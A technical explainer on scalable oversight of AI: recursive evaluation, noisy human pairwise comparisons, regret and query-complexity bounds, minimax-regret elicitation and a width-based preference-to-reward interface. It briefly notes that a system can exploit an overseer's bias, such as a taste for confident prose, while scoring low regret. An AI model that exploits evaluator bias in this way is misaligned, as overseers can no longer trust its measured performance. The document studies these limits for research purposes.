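# Scalable oversight from noisy human comparisons: regret guarantees, query rules and recursive evaluation

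## What an overseer can learn from comparisons, and what a regret guarantee promises

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when human attention is scarce or the systems' work is beyond what a person can check. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as making effective use of limited human oversight to align the training of AI models. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it more sharply as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both definitions and reports progress in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

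Suppose an AI system writes a 400-page essay on the causes of a war, with two thousand footnotes to archives in five languages. A historian asked to mark the whole essay out of 100 would mostly be guessing, but could compare two versions of a chapter and pick the better one more often than not. The overseer then has a stream of answers, some of them wrong, and has to decide what the system should do next and when to ask for another comparison.

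Mathematicians have proved guarantees for parts of this problem, but no known theorem covers all of it. Some theorems allow for errors in the answers. Others cover an overseer who asks only when the width is large, meaning that the answers so far still allow a wide range of values for an output's quality. A small body of work deals with judging a whole by its parts, and those parts by their own parts.

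### Judging the whole through its parts

Recursive evaluation means judging a large output by judging its parts, by judging critiques of it, or with the help of assistants trained on earlier judgements. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out an influential version. It builds on ordinary reward modelling, in which a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains against the model's predictions. The recursive form repeats this process, starting with an agent, A₁, that the user trains on a task simple enough to judge unaided. At each later step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate the work of agent Aₖ.

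Leike and colleagues give the example of a fantasy novel. Assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace the characters' development and assess the flow of the prose, and each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel. For the war essay, one assistant might check footnotes against the archives and another might summarise each chapter's argument. The scheme requires evaluation to be easier than production. Leike and colleagues concede that this can fail for a yes-or-no question, where the answer gives the user nothing to inspect, but they think it holds again if the user also wants an explanation. The assistants must also cover every part of the work between them, because the next agent may do anything with a part that nobody checks, such as the footnotes.

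The paper leaves open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. An argument similar to mathematical induction would show that the whole hierarchy is aligned, but it requires a bound on this accumulation and reward modelling that yields an aligned agent at each step.

Suppose the error at each level of recursive evaluation is e plus c times the error from the previous level. If c = ½, the total stays below 2e however many levels there are, but if c = 2, it reaches 31e at the fifth level. Leike and colleagues suggested dampening errors by using ensembles of agents and agents that look for mistakes, but they did not prove that these methods would work.

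*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups this proposal with iterated amplification, an older scheme that also splits a hard evaluation into simpler problems and recombines the answers. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out that existing protocols assume a single human can judge each part clearly and correctly, while some parts will remain hard to judge and experts will disagree about them. They also worry about errors in recombining the answers. For example, if ten research papers each suggest that a new AI system has no hidden agenda, but all rest on one shared assumption, a reader who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they call it an open question how often that is true.

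### Why ask people to compare

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argued in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that people's scores can be less informative than their comparisons, because people do not seem to compare two things by first scoring each. If they did, scores would never do worse than comparisons. Anyone could work out which of two chapters won from their scores, but nobody could recover the scores from the verdict, and by the data processing inequality, no manipulation of data can add information to it.

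Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They randomly assigned each task's 100 workers to score items or to compare them in pairs, then turned the scores into comparisons and counted the errors. The figures below come from the later version, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. The tagline and search tasks had no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.

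| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
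| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing gave fewer errors on six of the seven tasks, though the difference was large only for circles and piano notes. The 2014 version reported a scoring error of 46% for distances, which made the case for comparing look stronger. The times probably make comparing look faster than it is, because workers in that group saw the same questions grouped into pairs and so had fewer answers to give.

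A comparison may be cleaner and still carry only one bit. To weigh the one against the other, Shah and colleagues used minimax risk: the expected squared error of the best possible estimator on the worst possible set of true qualities. Take d items and n measurements, spread evenly. If each score has Gaussian noise of variance σ_c², the risk per item is

d σ_c² / n.

For comparisons with noise variance σ_o², the risk per item is also d σ_o² / n, multiplied by a constant that depends on how far apart the items can lie relative to the noise. So which method is better depends only on the noise, not on the amount of data or the number of items.

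The theorem's weakness is its constant, which lies between 0.0008κ and 5/κ², where κ shrinks as the possible quality differences grow. If the largest possible quality equals the noise level, κ is about 0.022, and the constant can be anything from about 0.00002 to about 10,000. The theorem therefore shows how the error scales but gives little indication of which method is more accurate on a given task. The practical advice is to collect a few answers of both kinds on questions with known solutions, measure the noise, and then choose. When answers from five workers were pooled at a time, comparing roughly halved the squared error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and made no real difference for spelling (0.358 against 0.350). The theory covers noisy comparisons at a single level, with all the pairs fixed in advance, so width plays no part in it.

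Scores have a further problem when raters are few. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rated captions from 1 to 5. Their average came close to the reference ratings, but individuals applied the scale quite differently. Averaging can even out such differences across eight raters, but a historian working alone has no other ratings to average with.

None of these tasks resembles judging a 400-page essay. For long texts, a comparison may well take more effort than a rating, because it means reading two texts instead of one. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, therefore let a comparison take more effort than a rating and asked how to split a budget of effort between them. Their model puts both kinds of answer on one scale by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose quality it also estimates.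 In simulations with 100 items, randomly chosen pairs and equal effort for both kinds of answer, mixing the two brought no gain, and comparisons alone did slightly better.

Mixing ratings and comparisons did help when a few items were far better than the rest, accuracy about the best items mattered most, and early ratings steered later comparisons towards promising items. In one such setting, where a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating and the items were sorted into known clusters, either method alone reached a weighted correlation of about 0.6 with the true scores. A mixture reached over 0.9, and almost any split between 10% and 90% did equally well.

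*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) uses a similar order to pick the best k items from a large pool. Evaluators first rate items thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives a rough ranking, and then compare the leading items to refine it. Both results show that mixing ratings and comparisons can help, but the evaluators were simulated, so it might not help with real historians.

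### A model of the overseer's mistakes

To prove anything, one needs a model of how the answers go wrong. Give every output x a hidden number u(x), its utility, which the reinforcement learning literature calls reward. When the overseer compares A with B, the model treats the answer as a random draw:

P(A beats B) = F(u(A) − u(B)).

The curve F, called the link function, turns a difference in utility into a probability. F increases with the difference, and F(0) = ½, so two equally good outputs each win half the time. The most common choice is the logistic curve, F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, a utility difference of 0.5 gives the better output a 62% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how developers of language models fit this model to people's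 choices between pairs of responses.

The steeper the curve, the more an answer reveals. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, assume that the steepness F′(x) is at least some α > 0 over the whole range of possible utility differences. The logistic curve has steepness 0.25 at a difference of 0 and about 0.197 at a difference of 1, so the slope α is roughly 0.2 if utilities run from 0 to 1. If they run from 0 to 5, α is about 0.007, and it falls exponentially as the range grows.

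Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy (the best rule for choosing outputs) can be impossible to identify when the overseer never errs, which corresponds to a link function that jumps straight from 0 to 1. Suppose one policy always writes a middling chapter, and another writes an excellent or a bad one with equal probability. The infallible overseer's comparisons reveal only that the excellent chapter is better than the middling one, which is better than the bad one. If the excellent chapter has utility 1 and the bad one has utility 0, the second policy averages 0.5, so it beats the first if the middling chapter's utility is 0.4 but loses if it is 0.6. An overseer's mistakes provide information about the gaps between utilities, because people confuse two chapters more often when the chapters are close in quality. Inferring those gaps requires knowing the link function F, and the same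 paper proves that the best policy can also be impossible to identify when F is unknown.

Even with F known, comparisons determine utilities only up to an additive constant. Adding 10 to every utility leaves every difference, and therefore every probability, unchanged. The overseer can learn that one draft is much better than another without learning whether either is good. This hardly matters for ranking drafts. Goldberger and Rudi warn that an algorithm that values learning the average quality will overvalue ratings, because knowing the average doesn't help separate the best items from the rest.

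The common constant matters a great deal when the task includes an absolute standard. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies a learner that picks two options each round, sees only which one wins, and must respect a constraint tied to a known baseline option. In one constructed case, the uncertainty about the common constant never shrinks, whichever pairs the learner chooses. Each time the learner falls back on the baseline, it adds to the total loss, so if these retreats grow in proportion to the number of rounds, the total loss does too.

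Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only better-or-worse labels can always find the most preferred language model, because the labels don't show how to weigh an improvement on one prompt against an improvement on another. Bradley–Terry estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. It would therefore treat fixing an obvious spelling error as about as important as removing dangerous medical advice, since nearly everyone prefers the better text in both cases.

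Their remedy is to ask people what they would pay for the better response. They collected over 25,000 such judgements, which labellers reported took 6–10% longer than plain choices. Training on them cut the squared error in predicting held-out payments by 56% compared with training on choices alone. The test favours training on payments because it scores both methods on payments, but it does show that the payments are not just noise.

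The guarantees for comparison-based learning assume a correct, known link function and, in effect, enough answers to estimate probabilities, so they are consistent with the impossibility result. Whitfill and Slocum doubt the first assumption and note that real datasets usually contain only one answer per pair.

### Regret, samples and queries

Suppose the AI system writes the essay as 10,000 paragraphs, each in one of two styles. Style A has utility 0.8 and style B has 0.6, though the system doesn't know this at the start. While it learns, it writes 1,500 paragraphs in style B. Each of them loses 0.2, so its regret is 300. In general, regret after T rounds is

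R(T) = Σₜ [u(best policy) − u(policy used in round t)].

Suppose also that the system had to write 3,000 paragraphs before it could commit to a style within 0.1 of the best, and that it asked the historian 1,000 times along the way. Its sample complexity at that accuracy is 3,000, and its query complexity is 1,000. Wang and colleagues also count interactions with the environment separately from calls on a human evaluator. A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. If it consulted the historian after every paragraph, it might have the same regret with ten times the queries. A system that tries out bad styles on purpose might learn from few samples but accumulate a large regret.

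A typical regret guarantee is that, with probability at least 95%, R(T) is at most C√T. If C = 5, the total loss is at most 500 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.05 per round, and at most 5,000 after a million rounds, or 0.005 per round. The bound on the average loss shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the bound on total loss grew in proportion to T, the bound on the average would stay constant.

The guarantee allows an occasional terrible paragraph, provided total regret stays within the bound. Regret is also measured against the best policy the system could have chosen, so if every available style is poor, a system with zero regret still writes a poor essay. Finally, the guarantee uses utility as the comparison model defines it. If the historian is consistently biased towards confident prose, the system will learn to write confidently, and its regret under that model will be low.

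### The price of noise

The number of answers needed to learn a utility difference to within ε depends partly on the slope of F. Since F rises by at least α for every unit of utility, two differences that lie ε apart produce probabilities at least αε apart. An overseer who knows the probability that A beats B to within αε can therefore use F to find the utility difference to within ε.

The second step is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. If m independent answers each count as 0 or 1, their average misses the true probability by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2mt²). Set t = αε, require this chance of failure to be at most δ, and solve for m:

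m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2α²ε²).

With α = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 4,600 answers for one pair of chapters. Halving either the slope or the acceptable error quadruples that number.

Direct scoring appears to need far fewer judgments. If people could give independent, noisy scores between 0 and 1 that averaged out to the true utility, the same inequality would require only about 184 scores to place one chapter within 0.1. That is fewer than the number of comparisons by a factor of 25, which is 1/α². This factor overstates the saving a little, because estimating a difference requires scores for both chapters. That takes about 369 scores for each, or 738 in all, which is still only about a sixth of the number of comparisons. But the calculation assumes that scores average out to the truth on a common scale, and doubt about that assumption is much of the reason for asking people to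 compare instead.

The figure of 4,600 answers is an upper bound because it uses the smallest slope anywhere on the curve. An evenly matched pair sits at the steepest point, where about 2,950 answers are enough. Learning which chapter is better can also take far fewer answers than learning by how much. If the gap between them is 0.3, a majority vote of about 420 answers picks the better one with 95% confidence. All these figures assume the answers are independent, so they don't apply to one historian answering the same question repeatedly.

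The factor 1/(α²ε²) also appears in algorithms for whole families of outputs. Wang and colleagues repeat each comparison a number of times that scales with this factor. Such algorithms can avoid making that many comparisons for every pair. A hundred chapters make 4,950 pairs, but the difference between A and C follows from the differences between A and B and between B and C. If utility also depends on a few shared features, such as the accuracy of the footnotes, each answer about one pair narrows the estimate for every other chapter with the same features.

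## Narrowing utility intervals with exact answers: minimax-regret elicitation

A historian who never made mistakes would not need to answer any question twice, and each answer would permanently narrow the range of utilities a chapter could have. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, show how to choose questions in this idealised case. They put a lower and an upper bound on every unknown utility and use the gap between them to decide what to ask. Their method does not cover noisy answers or recursive evaluation.

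### Choosing a policy from bounds alone

A Markov decision process models acting step by step. At each step the system is in some state s, takes an action a, earns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with a certain probability. Regan and Boutilier assume that the system is given these probabilities but only an interval containing each reward.

A policy determines f(s, a), how often the system takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less than earlier ones. The policy's value is the sum of f(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, or f·r for short. If the policy never takes action a in state s, f(s, a) is zero and r(s, a) doesn't affect the policy's value.

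If the system chooses policy f and the true rewards are r, it loses

R(f, r) = max_g (g·r − f·r),

where g ranges over all the policies it could have chosen. The maximum regret of f is the largest such loss for any rewards within the bounds. The system picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret, and that smallest value is the minimax regret. If it is 0.1, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than 0.1, whatever the true rewards are. "Regret" here means the loss from one final choice. It includes nothing lost while learning, because the system asks its questions before it acts.

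An older rule, maximin, picks the policy with the highest guaranteed value. Suppose one policy certainly earns 0.5 and another earns somewhere between 0.45 and 1. Maximin picks the first, which could be 0.5 worse than the second. Minimax regret picks the second, which can be at most 0.05 worse than the first.

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, had already developed the approach for one-off choices such as renting a car. They concede that under minimax regret, oddly, adding an option that the system doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Critics also find it too cautious compared with averaging over a person's probable utilities. Boutilier and colleagues answer that reliable probabilities for people's utilities are hard to get, and that a few questions usually reduce the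 worst-case regret so much that the caution loses little utility.

Regan and Boutilier find the minimax-regret policy by alternating between two calculations. The first finds the best policy against a short list of rivals. The second finds the rival and the rewards that would make that policy lose most, and adds them to the list. The process stops when the second calculation finds no larger loss than the list already implied. Because the search for the worst rival is slow on large problems, they also tested an approximation, whose average error in minimax regret was well under 10%.

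### Turning a bound into a comparison

The basic question is whether r(s, a) is at least b, where b is the midpoint of the interval. Either answer cuts the interval in half. The standard gamble, a device from decision analysis, turns this numerical question into a comparison. The best possible outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The person chooses between getting the outcome in question for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability b and the worst otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of b, so someone who prefers the certain outcome values it at more than b.

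Gambles also avoid the problem that Wang and colleagues found with infallible overseers, whose rankings don't reveal how far apart the utilities are. An overseer's choice between a middling chapter and a coin toss for an excellent or a bad one shows whether the middling chapter's utility is above or below the midpoint of the other two.

### Two rules for choosing the next question

Regan and Boutilier call an interval's width its gap. Their simplest rule, "halve largest gap", is to ask about the widest interval, regardless of how much that interval affects the decision.

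Under the "current solution" rule, the system first computes the minimax-regret policy f and the rival g that would make it lose most. It then asks about the reward with the largest value of

max{f(s, a), g(s, a)} × width(s, a).

A reward that neither policy collects scores zero, however wide its interval.

Suppose the system has to choose one of three drafts of a chapter. This is a single choice, so each frequency is either 0 or 1.

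| Draft | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width | Maximum regret if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The system picks A. In the worst case, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.8, so the loss is 0.2. Draft C can't be the best because its upper bound is below A's lower bound.

C has the widest interval, so under the halve-largest-gap rule the system asks whether C is worth at least 0.25. Maximum regret stays at 0.2 whatever the historian answers. Under the current-solution rule, the system considers only A and its rival B. B's interval is wider, so the system asks whether B is worth at least 0.6. If the answer is no, B can't beat A, and the system has proved with one question that A is the best draft.

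If the answer is yes, B's utility lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and the maximum regret is still 0.2. A now has the wider interval, so the system asks whether A is worth at least 0.75. If the answer is yes again, the maximum regret falls to 0.05. If it is no, B becomes the safer choice, with a maximum regret of 0.15.

Under the halve-largest-gap rule, the system would waste one question on C before asking the useful one about B. If there were fifty drafts like C, it would waste fifty questions first.

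The halve largest gap strategy guarantees that the minimax regret falls to any chosen level ε > 0 within a bounded number of questions. For a one-off choice among n options, the minimax regret can't exceed the width of the widest interval, because choosing the option with the highest upper bound loses at most the width of that option's interval. Every n questions at least halve the widest interval, so starting from width m, about n log₂(m/ε) questions bring the minimax regret down to ε. For the three drafts and ε = 0.01, 18 questions are enough. Boutilier and colleagues prove a more general version and show that some problems need this many questions. They prove no such bound for the current solution strategy, because an answer can leave the regret unchanged, as the first yes in the example did.

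### How many questions it took

Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 randomly generated decision processes, each with 10 states and 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. They combined each rule with two ways of choosing a policy, minimax regret and maximin. A simulated user answered every question correctly according to hidden true rewards.

Minimax regret with current solution did best. On average it found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown reward. Proving a policy optimal took more questions, though still fewer than 100. The system can't measure its true loss, so it has to keep asking until it has ruled out every reward function under which another policy would do better. For comparison, narrowing all 50 intervals to 1% of their starting width would take 350 questions.

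By the end of questioning, the better rule, current solution, had left the intervals at 67.8% of their original total length, while halve largest gap had cut them to 15.6%. Current solution asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few that mattered. Except in the earliest rounds, it also guaranteed a higher value than the maximin methods, which aim to maximize that guarantee.

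The second test involved sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the pairs. When the system chose policies by maximin instead, the current-solution query rule spread its questions over 68% of the pairs.

The car-rental problem of Boutilier and colleagues had 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. The current-solution strategy reduced the maximum regret from 18% of the best achievable utility to under 2% in 80 questions, averaged over 45 simulated customers. The halve-largest-gap strategy did poorly because it used questions on combinations of features that no available car had. Computing each question exactly took 83 seconds on average, but limiting the computation to five seconds produced questions that were almost as good.

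These systems mostly asked about bounds. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, also tried direct comparisons between partial descriptions of a car, such as two combinations of a few features. Strategies that included bound questions cut regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in under 40 questions. Comparisons alone did worse overall, though they were very effective for about the first ten questions. All these users were simulated and never wrong, so the results measure how well the rules choose questions but give little evidence of how people would cope with them.

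### Stopping when the weights are known

Minimax regret shows when a single decision is safe. A hospital system that changes its options every few years may want to learn the utility function itself, so that it can reuse the function. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, took this approach to allocating donor hearts in the United States. They asked people to compare outcomes for the whole allocation system, each described by six numbers, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance each heart travels.

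In the model, utility is a weighted sum, u(x) = w·x, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If someone prefers profile x to profile y, then w·(x − y) must be positive, which rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. Each question cuts the remaining set of weights roughly through its centre.

The system stops when the set's diameter, the largest distance between any two remaining weight vectors, is at most ε. The true weights and the estimate both lie in the set, so they are at most ε apart, and the estimated utility of any profile of length 1 is within ε of its true utility. This is stronger than low regret for a particular list of options, which may give the system no useful information about a new list.

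The cutting procedure has no known limit on how many questions it needs to reach a given diameter, and it can stall. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore switch after 30 questions to a second procedure, which sorts small random samples of profiles and uses the results to rule out others that can't be the best. The second procedure needs at most on the order of d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)) questions in expectation, where d is the number of objectives.

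They also prove that any method guaranteed to work for all weights needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε) exact comparisons. The proof counts possible sets of answers:

1. Choose a collection of weight vectors so far apart that no single estimate can be within ε of two of them. There is room for at least c(1/ε)^(d−1) such vectors, for some constant c.
2. Each comparison has three possible answers: x, y or a tie. Q comparisons can therefore produce at most 3^Q different records of answers.
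3. If there are fewer records than vectors, two vectors share a record. The method gives the same estimate for both, and it must be wrong for at least one.

So 3^Q must be at least c(1/ε)^(d−1), and taking logarithms gives the bound. With six objectives, halving ε adds only about three questions to this minimum. The bound is low because utility is a weighted sum. If utility can be any function that never falls when an objective improves, finding the outcome with the highest total utility for just two people can take exponentially many comparisons in d.

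In a study with 26 people recruited from academic communities, the procedure took 39.8 questions on average for ε = 0.05, with a range of 17 to 74. Each person then answered ten more random questions. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of these answers exactly, and 91.2% when predictions within 0.1 in utility counted as correct. Many of the misses were therefore close calls, which could reflect participants' mistakes or preferences that no weighted sum captures.

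### Why noise replaces the logarithm with 1/ε²

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, analysed one learner with and without noise. With exact answers it needs on the order of d log(√d/ε) questions. With noisy answers it repeats each question and takes the majority, which requires on the order of

log(1/δ) / (p₀ − ½)²

answers, where δ is the allowed chance of failure and p₀ = F(ε/√(d − 1)) is the probability of a correct answer when two options differ in utility by ε/√(d − 1). As ε shrinks, p₀ approaches ½ and the cost grows like 1/ε², as it did for a single pair of chapters.

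For d = 6, ε = 0.05 and the logistic link function, the formula for exact answers gives about 34 questions and the one for noisy answers about 32,000, ignoring constants and the log(1/δ) factor. Halving ε raises these figures to about 40 and 128,000.

The jump to 1/ε² occurs when errors become more common near the threshold. With a fixed error probability, the case covered in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023), the number of answers needed for binary search stays logarithmic. Finding one of 1,000 positions takes about 10 exact answers. If 10% of answers are wrong, the paper's formula gives about 21 for 95% confidence. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) studies errors that increase near the threshold. If answers there are within ε of a coin toss, searching n positions takes on the order of log(n)/ε² answers. Midpoint questions make such errors more common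 because each answer brings the next threshold closer to the true utility.

### How one wrong answer excludes the truth

Suppose draft A is worth 0.62 and draft B is worth 0.7, but the historian mistakenly says that B is worth less than 0.6. The system shrinks B's interval to 0.4–0.6 and selects A as the best draft with a maximum regret of zero, although choosing A actually loses 0.08.

More questions wouldn't help. The system would next ask whether B is worth at least 0.5, then 0.55, then 0.575. The historian would correctly say yes each time, and the interval would close in on 0.6 without ever reaching 0.7. Boutilier and colleagues note that their bound questions never allow an answer that contradicts an earlier one. This is convenient if users are perfect, but if they are fallible, no contradiction will ever expose the mistake.

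The risk grows quickly with the number of answers. If each of 40 independent answers is 99% likely to be right, the chance that none of them rules out the true utility is 67%. At 95%, the chance is 13%. People do make such errors. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) notes that they sometimes answer the same comparison differently when asked again. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) nevertheless assumes error-free answers in proving how fast its cutting method converges.

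A correct answer can also lead the system to exclude the true utility if the system misinterprets the answer. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) gives an example in which a person distorts probabilities, as psychologists have found people do, but the analyst assumes that the person simply averages utilities, so the analyst's set of possible utilities leaves out the true one. Standard gambles are vulnerable to this error because they rely on how people weigh probabilities.

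One remedy is to keep any weights that contradict an answer by no more than a small margin, as the method of Zilberstein and colleagues can do. This avoids discarding the true weights if people err only on close calls. In simulations with noise of up to 0.1 in utility, the method kept the error in the weights below 0.35. That was 30% less than the error with Ge and colleagues' method, but the target was 0.05.

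*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) describes another remedy, which lets the system disregard up to a fixed fraction of the answers. If the fraction is 5%, a utility function stays in the set after 40 questions if it contradicts no more than two answers. This protects against large mistakes as well as errors between nearly equal options, but someone has to choose the fraction in advance. If it is too low, the set can still exclude the true utility function, and if it is too high, the intervals stay wide and the system keeps asking questions. Confidence sets avoid this guess by calculating the margin from an explicit model of noise.

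## Asking only when candidate reward functions disagree: the preference-to-reward interface

A confidence set contains every utility function that fits the historian's answers within a margin wide enough that an unlucky run of answers rarely excludes the true function. Wang and colleagues use such a set to decide when to ask for a comparison. Their preference-to-reward interface is a program that connects a person who compares outputs to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs a number for every output. When the functions in the set roughly agree on that number, the interface supplies it without asking anyone. Their theorem covers noisy comparisons and width-based querying together, at a single level of evaluation.

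### How the interface produces a reward

A trajectory, written τ, is the complete record of one attempt at a task. For the essay-writing system it is a finished draft. The interface works as follows:

1. Before learning starts, the system acts at random once and keeps the result, τ₀, as a fixed reference. The confidence set B starts as the whole class R of utility functions under consideration.
2. The learning algorithm produces a draft τ and requests its reward. If the interface has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
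3. If τ is new, the interface runs the width test. It computes the largest value of [r(τ) − r(τ₀)] − [r′(τ) − r′(τ₀)] over all pairs r and r′ in B, and checks whether this is below 2ε₀.
4. If it is, the interface takes any function r in B and returns r(τ) − r(τ₀). This label costs no human effort.
5. If it isn't, the historian compares τ with τ₀ m times. The interface finds the utility difference r̂ that best matches the share of comparisons τ won, using the link function F, and returns r̂ as the label.
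6. After each such batch, the interface adds up every function's squared errors, (r(τ) − r(τ₀) − r̂)², over all the drafts it has asked about. It removes from B any function whose total exceeds a limit β.

Every label is relative to τ₀, so all rewards shift by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. Wang and colleagues also require the system to have produced both drafts, since people may struggle to compare artificial outputs such as random pixels. This requirement rules out the hypothetical gambles that exact elicitation relies on.

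### Three candidate functions and four drafts

Suppose there are only three candidate utility functions, and r₁ is the true one. Let ε₀ = 0.1, so the interface asks whenever the candidates' highest and lowest values for a draft differ by at least 0.2. Wang and colleagues set β = ε₀²/4, which is 0.0025 here. The table lists the drafts in order of arrival and gives each candidate's value for them, relative to the reference.

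| Draft | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Spread among remaining candidates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Free label |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | Question, removes r₂ |
| C | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Free label |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 | Question, removes r₃ |

Suppose the historian's answers about B give an estimate of 0.49. The squared errors are 0.0001 for r₁, 0.1521 for r₂ and 0.0016 for r₃, so the interface eliminates only r₂. The remaining candidates nearly agree about C, so the interface labels it without asking the historian. They disagree about D, so the interface asks, and the answers leave only r₁. With one candidate left, it never has to ask again.

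The order of the drafts matters. If C had come first, the spread would have been 0.6, and an accurate estimate near −0.2 would have removed both false candidates at once. But the learning algorithm chooses which drafts to write, and the interface can only accept or query each one as it arrives.

### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose a task has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. The theorem has three conditions:

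- The true utility function belongs to the class R. This is called realizability.
- The link function F is known, and its slope is at least α > 0 over every utility difference from −H to H.
- The learning algorithm tolerates errors in its rewards. Given C samples, it finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, even if every reward is off by as much as g(ε).

Wang and colleagues set ε₀ = g(ε)/2. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm and the interface together find a policy within ε of the best. The number of samples is still C, and the number of comparisons is on the order of

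d² / (α² g(ε)²),

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the eluder dimension of the class of utility functions, after adding an unknown constant to each.

The third condition is mild for tabular problems, where states and actions are few enough to list each reward separately. If each reward is off by at most ε/(4H), a policy's total reward over H steps changes by at most ε/4, so the best policy under the approximate rewards is still nearly best under the true ones.

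Any other algorithm can be converted into one that tolerates errors of 1/C with only a small increase in samples. But putting g(ε) = 1/C into the formula gives d²C²/α² comparisons, so the human's workload grows with the square of the sample complexity. Wang and colleagues' claim that the workload doesn't grow with the number of samples therefore depends on having an algorithm that tolerates larger errors.

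The interface has two simpler alternatives. One is to ask about every sample, which makes the workload proportional to C and interrupts training each time. The other is to learn a complete reward function first, as language-model developers usually do. Without a good existing dataset, this requires exploring widely enough to find the outputs that matter, which can be as hard as the original problem. The interface leaves exploration to the learning algorithm and interrupts it at most d times. However, the theorem doesn't bound regret, so the drafts the system writes during training may be poor.

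### Why the width test can fail only d times

With three candidates, the interface could ask about at most two drafts. Whenever the test fails, two remaining candidates differ by at least 2ε₀, so one of them is wrong by at least ε₀, and accurate answers remove it. In general, with N candidates, the interface could ask about at most N − 1 drafts. This bound sets no limit when the candidates are, for example, all weighted sums of ten features, because there are infinitely many.

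The eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced, replaces the count. Take a sequence of outputs x₁, x₂, and so on. Output xᵢ is ε-independent of the earlier ones if the class contains two functions f and g that nearly agree on all of them,

√( Σ_{j<i} (f(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ))² ) ≤ ε,

but differ on the new one, |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ ε. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every output is independent of those before it, at some common scale no smaller than ε. It measures how many times a new output can still be a surprise.

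The proof shows that the drafts the interface asks about form such a sequence:

1. With high probability, m comparisons bring each estimate within ε₀/(4√d) of the truth. Over d drafts, the true function's squared errors then total at most ε₀²/16. That is below β, so the true function stays in B.
2. When the test fails, some function in B is at least ε₀ away from the truth on the new draft.
3. That function also fits the earlier estimates, which are themselves close to the truth. On the earlier drafts, the root of its summed squared distance from the truth is at most ε₀/2 + ε₀/4, which is less than ε₀.
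4. So the new draft is independent of the earlier ones, and the sequence can't be longer than d.

This accounts for one factor of d in the theorem, and the other comes from m. Errors add up over as many as d drafts, so each estimate must be √d times more precise, which takes d times as many answers.

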